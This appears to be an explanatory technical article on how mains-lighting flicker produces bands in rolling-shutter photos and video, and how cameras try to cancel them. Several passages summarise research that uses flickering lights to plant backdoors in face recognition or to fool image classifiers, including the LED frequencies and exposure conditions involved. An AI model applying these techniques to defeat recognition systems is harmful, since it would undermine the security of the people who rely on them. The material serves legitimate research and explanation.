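# Flicker bands from mains lighting in rolling-shutter images, and their effect on vision models and face recognition

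## What are flicker bands, and where do they come from?

Flicker bands are light and dark stripes that appear in a photograph or video frame when the light on a scene changes while the camera is still reading out the image. They can appear even when the camera and the lights are working as intended. For example, a portrait taken under fluorescent office lights with an exposure of a thousandth of a second can show a few soft dark bands across the face and the wall behind it, even though the room looked evenly lit to everyone in it. In the next frame of the same burst, the bands have usually moved.

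Pictures like this are easy to make. For *BurstDeflicker*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 4,000 of them in 369 places, including offices, supermarkets and subway stations, using two ordinary Canon cameras on tripods and exposures between 1/1000 and 1/2000 of a second. They also photographed each scene with a longer exposure, 1/50 or 1/60 of a second depending on the local mains frequency, and the bands almost disappeared. So the bands depend on how the camera takes the picture as well as on the lamp.

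### Why lamps pulse

Mains electricity is alternating current. The voltage at a socket swings from positive to negative and back 60 times a second in North America and 50 times a second in most other places, according to *Exploring ENF for Information Forensics* by Hajj-Ahmad, Garg and colleagues. This rate is called the mains frequency and is measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second.

A lamp gives light whichever way the current flows. Mains current delivers equal power in both directions, and none at the moment the voltage passes through zero. Power therefore peaks twice in each mains cycle, so the lamp brightens and dims at twice the mains frequency. This rate, called the flicker frequency, is 100 times a second on a 50 Hz supply and 120 on a 60 Hz supply. One flicker cycle, from peak to peak, lasts 10 milliseconds on a 50 Hz supply and a little over 8 on a 60 Hz supply.

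Sheinin, Schechner and Kutulakos (2017), in *Computational Imaging on the Electric Grid*, start with an imaginary bulb that turns electric power into light instantly and so goes completely dark twice in every mains cycle. In real lamps, the light lags behind the voltage and generally never reaches zero, because a filament stays hot when the power drops to zero, the phosphor coating inside a fluorescent tube glows on for a moment, and electronics in the fitting may store some energy. Modulation depth, the size of a lamp's swing in brightness relative to its average brightness, varies widely. Among household LED bulbs alone, Sheinin and colleagues saw some that dimmed to a tenth of their maximum and others that stayed almost constant.

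LEDs vary so much because they respond to current very quickly, so any ripple that the driver (the circuit that feeds the LED) leaves in the current also appears in the light. *A flashing light may not be that flashy*, a review of how fast a flicker different animals can see, notes that some dimmers switch the LED fully on and off, usually 100 to 400 times a second, so a dimmed lamp can pulse at a rate largely unrelated to the mains frequency. Fluorescent tubes also vary. A tube on an old magnetic ballast, a coil that limits the current, flickers at twice the mains frequency. An electronic ballast drives the tube at 20,000 Hz or more, and the phosphor smooths out most of that flicker. A description such as "office tubes" is therefore not enough to predict whether a room's lighting will cause bands in a photograph.

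The mains frequency also varies slightly as the load on the grid changes, almost identically at every socket in a city. Forensic researchers recover this variation from the lamplight in a video and compare it with a record of the grid's frequency, which can expose an inserted clip. For most other purposes, flicker rates of 100 and 120 Hz are accurate enough.

### Why nobody in the room notices

A light that pulses fast enough looks steady to people, and the slowest rate at which this happens is the critical flicker fusion frequency. *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz* (Davis, Hsieh and Lee, 2015) reports that earlier research put the highest rate at which people see flicker at 50 to 90 Hz. This limit rises as the light gets brighter, so a bright enough lamp might visibly flicker at 100 Hz.

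Fernandez-Alonso, Innes and Read (2023), in *Peripheral Flicker Fusion at High Luminance*, looked for the point where the fastest flicker people can see stops rising with brightness. They dilated the pupils of five adults and showed them an extremely bright green light off to one side, where vision is quicker than at the centre. The limit levelled off at about 90 Hz for a smaller patch of light and about 100 Hz for a larger one. The sample was small, but these conditions make flicker much easier to see than office lighting does, so it is fairly safe to say that people in an ordinary room do not directly see the 100 or 120 Hz pulsing of its lamps.

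People can sometimes see fast flicker indirectly. In *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress*, Hibbard, Allen and colleagues (2026) describe an effect called the phantom array. When the eyes jump from one point to another past a pulsing light, each pulse lands in a different place on the retina, and the person sees a row of ghost lights. Davis and colleagues found that people could notice artefacts from a display running above 500 Hz if the picture on it had sharp edges. In the phantom array, the moving eye spreads a change in time out over space, and many cameras do the same without moving.

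### How a camera turns time into stripes

The light-sensitive cells of a digital camera collect electric charge while light falls on them. To take a picture, the camera empties each cell, waits for a period called the exposure time, and then reads how much charge has built up. Phones, webcams and cheap security cameras usually have a rolling shutter, which starts each row's exposure slightly after the previous row's. The delay from one row to the next is called the line time. It is tiny, but over a thousand rows or more it adds up to many milliseconds, which is long enough for a lamp to go through one or more flicker cycles.

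*Towards High-Frequency Tracking and Fast Edge-Aware Optimization* (2023) reproduces a photograph from a rolling-shutter camera in which someone switched off the lights partway through the frame. One part of the picture is bright and the other is dark, although the room was never half lit, because each row correctly records the light at a different moment.

Suppose the lamp dims a hundred times a second instead of switching off once, and the exposure time is one millisecond, a tenth of a flicker cycle. If the top row collects its light at a peak, it comes out bright. Rows further down start later, when the lamp is fading, and come out a little darker. About five milliseconds after the start, the camera reaches rows whose whole exposure falls in the dip, and these form the middle of a dark band. Five milliseconds later, the lamp is at its peak and the rows are bright again. If the camera takes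 20 milliseconds to get through the frame, the picture has two dark bands. All the cells in a row collect light at the same time, so each band runs the full width of the picture, across both the face and the wall.

The bands are soft partly because most lamps dim and brighten gradually. The exposure time is also generally much longer than the line time (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2021, *They See Me Rollin'*), so neighbouring rows collect nearly the same light and even a sudden change is spread over many rows.

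This also explains the slow-shutter pictures in *BurstDeflicker*. At 1/50 of a second under 100 Hz flicker, every row collects light for exactly two flicker cycles, so it receives the same total light wherever in the cycle it starts. Camera makers use this fact in their anti-flicker controls. If the exposure is shorter than one cycle, the rows no longer receive equal amounts of light. Exposure time also matters with other pulsing sources. *VDFP* (2026), a paper about filming electronic screens, reports that shorter exposures typically make the banding worse.

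Flicker bands run parallel to the sensor's rows, so their direction in the picture depends on how the sensor is oriented. *It Takes Two* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats this alignment and the bands' regular repetition as the two marks of lamp flicker. The rows of a phone's sensor usually run along the phone's long side, so a selfie taken with the phone upright is likely to show vertical bands on the face, while a webcam on a monitor gives horizontal ones.

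With a global shutter, all rows start and stop their exposure together, so every row records the same part of the flicker cycle and the whole picture comes out bright or dim. In video at 30 frames a second under 100 Hz flicker, each frame comes three and a third cycles after the last, so the overall brightness repeats every three frames. At 25 frames a second the gap is exactly four cycles, so every frame has the same brightness, which may be dim. Global shutters are rarer in consumer cameras because the sensor has to store each cell's charge until it is read, and Köhler and colleagues note that the extra memory makes the chip larger and more expensive.

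### What flicker bands are easy to mistake for

Moiré is the broad rippling pattern that appears when two fine, regular grids overlap, such as the weave of a jacket and the grid of cells on a sensor. *RIFLE* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes moiré to interference in space and flicker banding to a mismatch in time. The paper covers photographs of screens, but the distinction also holds for ceiling lamps, since moiré needs no change in the light and appears under steady sunshine. Moiré also changes shape when the photographer steps back, while flicker bands keep their spacing because distance does not affect the timing of the rows.

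The rolling shutter also causes skew. A car driving past during the readout moves slightly before the camera reaches the lower rows, so it leans in the picture. Skew distorts the shapes of objects but doesn't change their brightness. Unlike skew, which requires movement, flicker bands can appear across a still face.

Row noise is harder to distinguish from flicker bands by eye, because it also follows the sensor's rows. The circuits that read a row can add a small error to every cell in it, making the whole row slightly too light or too dark. These errors typically change abruptly from one row to the next, whereas flicker bands brighten and darken gradually over hundreds of rows. Row noise is also most visible in the shadows. The decisive test is to take a picture with the lens cap on, which removes flicker bands by blocking the light but leaves row noise, because that comes from the electronics.

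Stripes in photographs of screens are more similar to flicker bands from mains lighting. Many screens control their brightness by pulsing, and a rolling shutter turns those pulses into bands, just as it does with a lamp. But the patterns from screens vary more and are sometimes tilted or warped, and Zhu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their work covers fluorescent lamps or room lighting. Findings about screens are therefore weak evidence about flicker bands in offices.

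How an experiment produces its bands also matters. Some researchers photograph real lamps. Others darken rows in clean pictures by computer, which is easy and gives exact control, but the images are only as realistic as the pattern they apply. A third group creates bands deliberately with its own light source. Köhler and colleagues, for example, pointed a laser at the camera and switched it on and off. A laser can be much brighter than a ceiling lamp and can pulse at whatever rate the experimenter chooses, so damage from a laser is not enough to show that ordinary lighting would do the same.

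### Some terms from machine learning

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as "bicycle" or "dog", after training on many labeled examples. Face recognition usually has to work on people who were not in the training data, so it compares faces instead. A network turns each face image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and is trained to produce similar embeddings for images of the same person and dissimilar ones for different people. The match threshold is the minimum similarity at which the system accepts two embeddings as the same person.

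Enrolment is the capture of the reference image that the system later checks a person against. This might happen at a reception desk on the first day of a job. A false match occurs when the system accepts somebody else as that person. A stricter threshold makes false matches rarer but also turns away more of the right people. Many systems add a liveness check, which tests whether the camera is facing a living person or a photograph, screen or mask.

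Attacks on such systems include adversarial perturbations and backdoors. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often one that a person would overlook or think harmless, chosen to make a trained model give the wrong answer. An attacker plants a backdoor earlier by tampering with the model or its training data, for instance by adding a particular pattern to some training images and labelling them falsely. The model then works normally until that pattern, called the trigger, appears in an input. Stripes can serve as the trigger, and Köhler and colleagues cite earlier work that used the rolling shutter to plant a backdoor in the training data of a face recognition system.

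A shortcut cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. It can arise without an attacker. For example, if every training picture of one employee came from a room with flickering tubes, and nobody else's did, a model could identify that employee in training by the stripes alone. The stripes would stop being useful once the tubes were replaced with lamps that don't flicker.

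## What decides how wide, dark and coloured the bands are?

A short calculation gives the darkness and width of a flicker band. The darkness depends on the lamp, the exposure time and any steady light in the room, while the width depends on the flicker frequency and the camera's line time.

### How dark the bands are

Take a lamp whose light rises and falls smoothly. Its brightness at time t is

L(t) = L0 [1 + m cos(2πft)]

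where L0 is the average brightness, f is the flicker frequency and m is the modulation depth. With m = 0.3, the light swings between 30% above its average and 30% below it.

A sensor row that starts collecting light at time s stops at s + T, where T is the exposure time. The average light it receives is the integral of L(t) from s to s + T, divided by T. This works out as

L0 [1 + m · (sin(πfT)/(πfT)) · cos(2πf(s + T/2))]

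The cosine at the end depends on when the row starts, so it changes from row to row and produces the bands. The fraction in the middle is the same for every row and gives the share of the lamp's swing that remains after the averaging. Row brightness therefore varies above and below its mean by

m · |sin(πfT)/(πfT)|

The product fT is the number of flicker cycles in one exposure. When fT is close to 0, the fraction is close to 1 and the bands are nearly as deep as the lamp's own swing in brightness. When fT is a whole number, the sine is zero and the bands vanish. Between whole numbers the bands return, but they are weaker at longer exposures because the fraction can't exceed 1/(πfT). A 1/30-second exposure under 100 Hz flicker leaves less than a tenth of the lamp's swing.

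The table gives the swing for a lamp with m = 0.3 and no other light in the room. These values are calculated from the formula, not measured.

| Exposure time | Swing under 100 Hz flicker | Swing under 120 Hz flicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 s | 30% | 29% |
| 1/200 s | 19% | 15% |
| 1/120 s | 6% | 0 |
| 1/100 s | 0 | 5% |

An exposure that suits one mains frequency leaves faint bands under the other.

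Few lamps flicker in a perfect cosine, but the calculation extends to other shapes. *Invisible Perturbations* (Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, 2020), a paper about fooling image classifiers with a specially driven lamp, averages the light over each row's exposure in the same way for any waveform. A repeating waveform is a sum of smooth waves at f, 2f, 3f and so on, and the averaging reduces each of them by its own fraction. An exposure lasting a whole number of flicker cycles cancels them all, so it removes the bands whatever the shape of the flicker. Shorter exposures usually weaken the faster waves most, which is one reason bands look smoother than the lamp's waveform.

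Steady light, such as daylight from a window, weakens the bands because it adds the same brightness to every row. If it is k times as strong as the flickering lamp's average light, the average brightness rises by a factor of (1 + k) while the swing between light and dark rows stays the same size, so the bands' contrast falls by that factor. Daylight as strong as the lamp halves the contrast, and daylight three times as strong cuts it to a quarter. Because k can vary within a picture, someone sitting side-on to a window is likely to have weaker bands on the cheek facing the glass than on the other.

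The formula describes light, but pixel values in a saved image are not proportional to light because cameras normally brighten the darker tones with a curve called gamma correction. Sayles and colleagues use the standard exponent of 2.2 for this curve. With that exponent, a row that received 30% less light than average has pixel values only about 15% lower.

### How wide the bands are

One full band, meaning a dark stripe and the bright stripe next to it, covers the rows that the camera starts during one flicker cycle:

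rows per band = (1/f) / (line time)

Suppose a camera starts 75,000 rows a second, which gives a line time of about 13 microseconds. Under 100 Hz flicker, each band covers 750 rows, so a 3,000-row image holds four bands. A face that fills a third of the image's height spans 1,000 rows, or about 1.3 bands. Under 120 Hz flicker, each band covers 625 rows and the same face spans 1.6 bands.

Real phones are in the same range. Sayles and colleagues used a Samsung Galaxy S7 with a line time of about 10 microseconds and 3,024 rows, so 100 Hz flicker produces about three bands in the picture, each about 1,000 rows high. A faster readout produces fewer, wider bands.

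Shrinking an image makes its bands narrower in pixels but does not change how many there are. If software crops the face in the first example and shrinks it to 100 rows, the crop still contains 1.3 bands. The number of bands across a face equals the flicker frequency multiplied by the time the camera takes to read the rows that the face occupies.

Mains flicker therefore shades a face broadly, a little like a soft shadow. It might darken the forehead and chin and leave the nose bright. A light would have to pulse 1,500 times a second to put twenty fine stripes on the same face. The exposure would also need to be very short, since a 1/1000-second exposure preserves only about a fifth of a smooth 1,500 Hz variation in brightness. Fine, dense stripes on a face are therefore unlikely to come from the 100 or 120 Hz flicker of an ordinary lamp, although a faster-pulsing light could produce them.

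### How deeply real lamps flicker

The imaginary bulb that turns electric power straight into light fits the formula exactly. Power is proportional to the square of the voltage, and squaring a sine wave gives another smooth wave, at twice the frequency, that just touches zero. Its modulation depth is therefore 1, the highest possible for a smooth wave. Real lamps have other waveforms, and most have a smaller swing.

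Lighting engineers usually express modulation depth as percent flicker, which is the difference between the highest and lowest brightness in a cycle divided by their sum. For a smooth wave, this equals m. Sheinin and colleagues saw the household LED bulbs dim to a tenth of their maximum brightness, which is a percent flicker of about 82.

Poplawski and Miller, in *Exploring flicker in Solid-State Lighting*, measured 22 conventional lamps and 93 LED products at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. They put each in a light-tight box with a photosensor and recorded the waveform on an oscilloscope. The conventional lamps had at most 40% flicker, with fluorescent lamps on magnetic ballasts at the top of that range and incandescent bulbs near the bottom.

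DOE's *Flicker*, a US Department of Energy fact sheet from March 2013, reports a modulation of 37% for a compact fluorescent on a magnetic ballast. It reports between 1.8% and 13.4% for five other conventional lamps (two incandescent bulbs, two compact fluorescents with electronic ballasts and a metal halide lamp). Hibbard and colleagues put the modulation of incandescent bulbs in general well below 20%. The table's value of m = 0.3 is therefore a little lower than for an old magnetic-ballast tube and far higher than for most other conventional lamps.

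Light from a tube with an electronic ballast flickers at 20,000 Hz, so an exposure of 1/1000 of a second averages over twenty cycles, and less than 2% of the flicker can remain in the image. Any visible bands from such a tube come from the slower 100 or 120 Hz ripple that the ballast lets through.

LEDs cover almost the whole scale, from 0.4% to 99% among the six in the DOE fact sheet. Their type is a poor predictor, since two bulbs of the same shape measured 0.4% and 97.2%. When Sheinin and colleagues plotted lamp waveforms together, they had to magnify one LED's curve tenfold to show that it was not flat, and shrink another's to a third to fit it on the page.

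Percent flicker doesn't measure the shape of the wave, so Poplawski and Miller also calculated the flicker index, the share of a cycle's light that lies above the average. A smooth wave that falls to zero scores 0.318, and a lamp that is fully on for half of each cycle and off for the rest scores 0.5. Almost half of the LED products scored below 0.05, which for a smooth wave means a modulation depth under about 16%. Another cluster scored between 0.4 and 0.5, more than any smooth wave can reach, so those lamps were switching more or less on and off. They would give bands with much harder edges than a tube.

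Poplawski and Miller tried to choose LED products that represented the market at the time, but they say their results are not statistically representative of any type of product. The LED examples in the DOE fact sheet were chosen to show how much LED products vary. All of these products are old. The DOE fact sheet already noted that newer generations flickered less, and Hibbard and colleagues write that most present-day drivers supply direct current with varying amounts of ripple. Today's LEDs therefore probably flicker less on average than these did.

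The flicker's frequency is easier to predict than its depth. Poplawski and Miller found that nearly all the LED products whose main frequency they could identify flickered at 120 Hz. *Measuring System for Determining the Quality of LED Light Sources* describes a household bulb that fluctuated most strongly at 100 Hz on a 50 Hz supply.

The main exception is pulse-width dimming, which switches the LED fully on and off. *SSL Flicker Fundamentals and Why We Care* (Miller and Poplawski, 2014) shows the waveform of a dimmed LED panel, of the type used in office ceilings, pulsing at about 250 Hz. It also lists the products most likely to flicker, which include LEDs with cheap drivers and LEDs on dimmers that cut off part of each mains cycle. According to LEDs Magazine's *DOE publishes report on the accuracy of flicker meters* (2016), light from pulse-width products can contain frequency components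 far above 120 Hz, which made commercial flicker meters disagree.

On the camera in the example, a 250 Hz pulse gives bands of 300 rows, with ten in the picture and about three on the face. Suppose the panel is on for half of each cycle and the exposure is 1/1000 of a second. In every band, about 75 rows get no light from the panel and another 75 get it for their whole exposure, with two ramps of 75 rows between the dark and fully lit rows. If a user dims the panel further, the dark stripes widen. A panel dimmed by pulsing is the kind of ordinary lighting most likely to produce strong, fairly narrow stripes on a face, even when the lamp and camera are working properly.

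### Reading a lamp from its flicker

Lamps of the same type have very similar waveforms, and Sheinin and colleagues used this to identify lamps from a distance. For their 2017 work, they built a camera that plugged into a wall socket and masked and unmasked its pixels 2,700 times a second in step with the mains. This gathered enough light to picture each small part of the flicker cycle. They also recorded the waveforms of many bulbs on a single socket in Haifa and divided each curve by its average so that only its shape remained.

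To identify a lamp in a scene, they divided its signal by its average brightness in the same way and compared the result with every curve in the collection. They tried each curve in three positions because electricity companies deliver power as three alternating voltages, or phases, a third of a mains cycle apart, and each socket connects to one of them. Two lamps of the same type on different phases have the same waveform, but one peaks a third of a flicker cycle after the other. The program chose the bulb type and position with the smallest mismatch. Across Haifa Bay, it recognised street lamps kilometres away. These were spread almost evenly over the three phases, at 36%, 33% and 30%.

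Lamp timing can be less consistent on other grids. *Hypertemporal Imaging of NYC Grid Dynamics* (2016) describes observing between 50 and 100 light sources in New York for an hour. Some kept stable timing relative to the rest, while others drifted. The paper attributes the drift to changes in the grid, and notes that transformers and local demand also affect an individual lamp's timing.

In *Rolling Shutter Imaging on the Electric Grid* (2018), Sheinin, Schechner and Kutulakos replaced the special camera with a smartphone and recovered a lamp's waveform and grid phase from a single photograph. This is possible because, at 75,000 rows a second, a column of pixels on a blank wall contains 750 readings of each 100 Hz cycle. The exposure has to be short, because a row exposed for a whole cycle averages out the flicker. The lamp's pattern also has to stand out from the light and dark parts of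 the scene, which is harder on a face than on a blank wall.

### Why some bands have colour

The bands are tinted if the lamp's red, green and blue light rise and fall by different proportions or at different times, and neutral in colour otherwise.

A fluorescent lamp can produce coloured bands on its own. The coating in a typical tube mixes phosphors that glow in different colours and fade at different rates after each pulse of current, with blue usually fading fastest. For example, if blue light swings by 40% either side of its average and red by 20% (invented figures), blue falls to 60% of its average at the dimmest moment and red to 80%, so the dark bands look yellowish. At the peak, blue reaches 140% and red 120%, so the bright bands look slightly blue. Sheinin and colleagues measured a compact fluorescent lamp through coloured filters and recorded a separate waveform for each colour,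 because a single brightness curve would not fully describe the lamp's light.

Two lamps on different grid phases can also colour the bands. If one lamp is warm and the other cool, they peak at different times, and the picture gets alternating warm and cool stripes. Daylight mixed with light from a warm lamp has a similar effect. The daylight is constant, so its share of the light grows when the lamp dims, and the dark bands turn bluish.

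If lamps have the same colour, spreading them over several phases makes the bands weaker. When the flicker is a smooth wave, two equally bright lamps on different phases together have half the modulation depth of one lamp, and three, one on each phase, cancel each other's flicker completely. Sheinin and colleagues say that electricians spread lamps over the phases to balance the load on the grid and to make flicker less noticeable. The cancellation depends on position, because a desk directly under one fitting gets most of its light from that fitting, so most of that fitting's flicker remains.

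### How researchers simulate the bands

In *BurstDeflicker*, Qu and colleagues also add bands to clean pictures by computer. They begin with the idea that a picture is the reflectance of the scene multiplied by the light falling on it. They split the light into a steady part and a flickering part, L_f. If the steady part is k times as strong as the average flickering part, avg(L_f), then

flickering picture = clean picture × [1 + (L_f / avg(L_f) − 1) / (k + 1)]

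This divides by (1 + k), as the band formula does. It also corrects an earlier method, which treated the clean picture as the scene without the flickering lamp. Qu and colleagues keep the lamp in the clean picture at a constant, effective brightness, because the aim is to remove the lamp's flicker and keep its light.

They then choose one of three waveforms for L_f. Write θ for 2π × (mains frequency) × y / (rows per second) + φ, where y is the row number and φ sets where in the cycle the picture begins. The waveforms are:

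- full-wave, for fluorescent lamps: A × |cos θ|
- half-wave, for incandescent bulbs: A × cos θ when that is positive, and zero otherwise
- pulse-width, for LEDs: A when cos θ is greater than cos(πD), and zero otherwise

A is the lamp's strength in each colour channel, and D is the fraction of time the LED is on. Qu and colleagues set the mains frequency to 50 or 60 Hz, let k vary from 0 to 1, and use between 100,000 and 160,000 rows a second for pictures of 512 by 512 pixels.

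These settings give darker bands than most real lamps do. All three waveforms drop to zero, and the steady light is never stronger than the flickering light, so the darkest rows can have at most half the brightness of the clean picture. A magnetic-ballast tube with 37% flicker and no daylight would leave the darkest rows at about 63% of the clean picture's brightness.

Some of the frequencies are also wrong. The half-wave and pulse-width patterns repeat once per mains cycle, at 50 or 60 Hz, but ordinary incandescent bulbs flicker at twice that rate, as *Hypertemporal Imaging of NYC Grid Dynamics* confirms for a 60 Hz supply. Dimmed LEDs generally pulse even faster.

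A picture of 512 rows at these row rates takes between 3.2 and 5.1 milliseconds to read, about a third to three-fifths of a full-wave flicker cycle, so many of the simulated pictures contain only part of a band. The equations also leave out the exposure time. This makes little difference to the fluorescent pattern at 1/1000 of a second, but it gives the LED pattern sharp edges that a real exposure would soften. If L_f is averaged separately for each colour, A cancels out, and the method cannot reproduce the tints from phosphors fading at different speeds.

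This may not matter much for Qu and colleagues, who use the simulated pictures to pretrain a restoration network before training it on photographs of real flicker. But a study that tested a vision model only on bands like these could easily overestimate the effect of ordinary office lights. To imitate a particular room, a researcher would need the lamp's measured waveform, the camera's line time, the exposure time and a realistic amount of steady light.

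### How the bands move in video

In video, the position of the bands depends on the frame rate as well. *Frame Rate, Not the Grid* (2026) gives the time at which the camera exposes a row as

time = (frame number / frame rate) + (row number × readout time / number of rows)

The second part produces the bands within one frame, and the first part determines where they start in the next frame. If the lamp completes a whole number of flicker cycles between frames, every frame begins at the same point in the cycle and the bands stand still. This happens with 120 Hz flicker at 24 or 30 frames a second, and with 100 Hz flicker at 25 frames a second.

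With 100 Hz flicker at 30 frames a second, the extra third of a cycle between frames shifts the bands by a third of their spacing, or 250 rows on the example camera, so they return to their original position every third frame. With 120 Hz flicker at 25 frames a second, they shift by a fifth of their spacing and return every fifth frame.

In *It Takes Two*, Qu and colleagues show that two frames of a burst can match closely apart from this shift. They mathematically split two consecutive frames into waves of different sizes and swapped the waves' phases, which record where the peaks fall. This also swapped the flicker patterns between the frames.

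The camera usually pauses between frames. At 75,000 rows a second, it reads a 1,080-row frame in 14.4 milliseconds. At 30 frames a second, it then pauses for almost 19 milliseconds, which is nearly two cycles of 100 Hz flicker. These pauses leave gaps in the signal when forensic analysts join the rows of successive frames together. Vatansever, Dirik and Memon (2019), in *Analysis of Rolling Shutter Effect on ENF based Video Forensics*, worked out how the gaps shift the apparent flicker frequency and weaken the signal.

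Bands that should stand still usually drift slowly. The New York study reports that the grid's frequency varies by about 0.02 Hz, which changes the flicker frequency by 0.04 Hz, enough to move the bands by one spacing in 25 seconds. Many cameras sold as recording 30 frames a second actually record 29.97, which moves the bands by one spacing about every eight seconds. With such a camera, the bands would drift by about a quarter of their spacing during a two-second face check, so a dark band that started on someone's forehead could still cover much of it at the end.

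## Why do cameras with anti-flicker settings still record bands?

Most cameras have a function meant to prevent flicker bands, but face recognition research sometimes gives it a confusing name. In *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) used a flickering LED to plant a backdoor. They warn twice that ordinary fluorescent lamps could put stripes on pictures from cameras without an "aliasing module", but never define the term.

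The optical anti-aliasing filter, a thin layer in front of many sensors that blurs very fine detail to prevent moiré, does not reduce flicker bands, however narrow they are. It mixes light that arrives at neighbouring points at the same instant, while the bands come from changes in the light over time.

Li and colleagues probably mean anti-flicker control, since both warnings concern lamps that flicker with the mains. In signal processing, "aliasing" happens when samples are too far apart to follow a fast signal. This occurs in video, where 100 Hz flicker filmed at 30 frames a second looks like a pattern that repeats ten times a second. Within a single picture, though, the camera samples the light once per row, tens of thousands of times a second. That is easily fast enough to follow the lamp, so the bands accurately record its flicker.

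### How a camera finds the flicker frequency

A camera with anti-flicker control first determines whether the light flickers at 100 or 120 Hz. It then restricts the exposure time to multiples of 1/100 or 1/120 of a second, respectively, so that every row collects light for whole flicker cycles. Flicker is easy to avoid once the mains frequency is known, according to *An automatic flicker detection method for embedded camera systems* (Poplin, 2006). To detect the flicker frequency, a camera uses either a separate light detector or its own images, according to *Illumination flicker correction and frequency classification methods* (Tajbakhsh and Grigat, 2007).

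*Automatic Flicker Frequency Detection Device and Method*, a US patent (Poplin, Zelman and colleagues, 2007), describes how a camera can detect the flicker frequency from its images. The camera first averages the brightness of each row. All the cells in a row record the same part of the flicker cycle, so averaging keeps the flicker at full strength while evening out much of the scene. The camera doesn't need every row. Taking every tenth row of a 480-row sensor, for example, gives 48 values.

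In a busy picture, the scene can still be a hundred or a thousand times stronger than the flicker, so the camera subtracts one frame's row averages from the next frame's. This cancels things that haven't moved, such as walls and furniture, and leaves the bands, which usually move between frames.

Finally, the camera compares what is left with waves at 100 and 120 Hz. Poplin and colleagues recommend comparing them over a twentieth of a second, in which the 100 Hz wave completes exactly five cycles and the 120 Hz wave exactly six. Over that interval, a pure 100 Hz signal has no correlation with the 120 Hz wave, so the camera can't confuse them. The two waves are harder to tell apart over a much shorter interval. For example, a 1,080-row frame that takes 14.4 milliseconds to read contains only 1.4 cycles of the 100 Hz wave and 1.7 of the 120 Hz wave.

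The subtraction fails when the bands stay in the same place from frame to frame, because they cancel along with the static scene. This happens with 120 Hz flicker at 30 frames a second, a very common combination. Poplin and colleagues suggest changing the frame rate slightly during detection to make the bands move.

Detecting flicker from images also requires the flicker to be visible. Huawei states this requirement in its documentation for an image-processing system and warns that heavy image noise can spoil the result. The version it describes can detect only 50 Hz lighting. In Huawei's example, the camera may keep the wrong setting after someone turns off a 50 Hz room light and turns on a 60 Hz television.

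In principle, new bands would reveal such a change. But libcamera's *Add controls for AEC/AGC flicker avoidance*, a proposal for an open-source camera system, leaves it to each implementation whether the camera keeps looking for other frequencies while it cancels one. The proposal also allows for a period after startup when the camera has not yet detected any flicker. A face recognition system that saves one of the first frames after the camera starts could therefore record bands.

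### Where the setting appears

Android calls the function antibanding. The default in the Android Developers documentation is automatic on phones that support it, and either 50 or 60 Hz on others. According to the documentation, the exposure routine will prevent banding, but this applies only while the phone controls the exposure. If an app sets the exposure itself, the antibanding mode has no effect, and the app has to choose an exposure time that avoids bands. The phone can help by reporting the flicker it detects.

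Computers have a similar setting called power line frequency. In Linux it originally offered 50 Hz, 60 Hz and off. *Add AUTO option for the V4L2_CID_POWER_LINE_FREQUENCY control* (Nawrocki) added an automatic option for devices that can detect the frequency. Microsoft's *KSPROPERTY_VIDEOPROCAMP_POWERLINE_FREQUENCY* documents the Windows equivalent. USB cameras often have the setting too, according to a libcamera patch that Plowman (2023) discusses in *Implement AeFlickerMode*. Automatic detection is less widespread, and was still unsupported on Raspberry Pi cameras when Plowman's *Handle AEC/AGC flicker controls* added the manual settings in 2023.

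Surveillance cameras often leave the choice of anti-flicker setting to the installer. One FLIR menu offers "Outdoor", 50 Hz and 60 Hz. Mobotix's *Horizontal banding lines rolling through live image (flickering)* tells users to switch from "No Artificial Light" to the local mains frequency, and says that no standard values exist, so the installer has to test on site. It also says that bands may occur when the exposure time is close to one cycle of the light source, and gives 1/50 of a second at 50 Hz as an example. The opposite is true for mains lamps, since an exposure of 1/50 of a second cancels 100 Hz flicker.

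Leaving a camera on its outdoor setting in an office lobby effectively turns off anti-flicker control. Even a correctly set camera may prioritize exposure over flicker cancelling. THine Solutions' *Set Flicker Cancel Priority*, for a controller used in a USB camera, describes a choice between the two. The default is correct exposure "without considering flicker".

### When the exposure has to be short

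No exposure shorter than one flicker cycle can cancel the flicker, and cameras have several reasons to use one.

Bright light is one reason. Most phones have a fixed lens opening, so in a bright scene they can only lower the sensor's sensitivity and then shorten the exposure. Huawei describes a normal anti-flicker mode that never uses an exposure shorter than 1/100 or 1/120 of a second, and so overexposes bright scenes. If a scene needs 1/400 of a second, an exposure of 1/100 collects four times the light it needs, and pale skin or a white shirt may come out as a featureless patch. A camera can keep that detail by shortening the exposure, but it then records the bands.

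The severity of the bands then depends on the source of the extra light. Daylight weakens them, but more lamps of the same kind flickering in step do not. The bands are therefore worse when a bright lamp is close to the face than when the light comes from a sunny window.

Li and colleagues rely on this in their attack, and advise keeping the LED bright so that the phone chooses a short exposure. A Samsung Galaxy S10 and a Huawei Mate 30 Pro, both on automatic exposure, recorded clear stripes from an LED about half a metre away. The test shows that automatic exposure on a good phone doesn't always prevent stripes. It doesn't show how either phone would perform under office lamps, because the bands were made on purpose, at frequencies between about 220 and 446 Hz.

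Movement is another reason for short exposures. Someone walking across the view at 1.4 metres a second moves 14 millimetres during an exposure of 1/100 of a second. If their face is 150 millimetres wide and fills a crop 100 pixels across, it smears over about nine pixels. At 1/1000 of a second, the smear is about one pixel. At a turnstile or in a corridor, there is good reason to tolerate bands to get a sharp face, particularly when people don't stop.

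Manufacturers offer settings that shorten exposure to reduce motion blur. FLIR's surveillance menu includes a shutter priority mode that reduces motion trails, and FLIR's *Auto Algorithm Control* describes an exposure priority mode for fast motion that starts at 5 milliseconds. That is half a cycle of 100 Hz flicker, short enough for a rolling-shutter camera to record clear bands. An upper limit on exposure can unintentionally have the same effect. In Huawei's *hi_isp_antiflicker*, this limit takes precedence when it is shorter than the anti-flicker minimum.

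High-dynamic-range capture can also record bands, because it combines a long exposure for the shadows with a short one for the highlights. For example, a phone might combine frames taken at 1/100 and 1/800 of a second. Under 100 Hz flicker, the first frame has no bands, but the second records nearly all of the lamp's variation in brightness. The combined picture takes its brightest areas mostly from the short frame, so bands could appear on a lit forehead but not on the shaded side of the same face. Qu and colleagues list high-dynamic-range imaging, high-speed photography and slow-motion video among the areas where flicker is especially prevalent.

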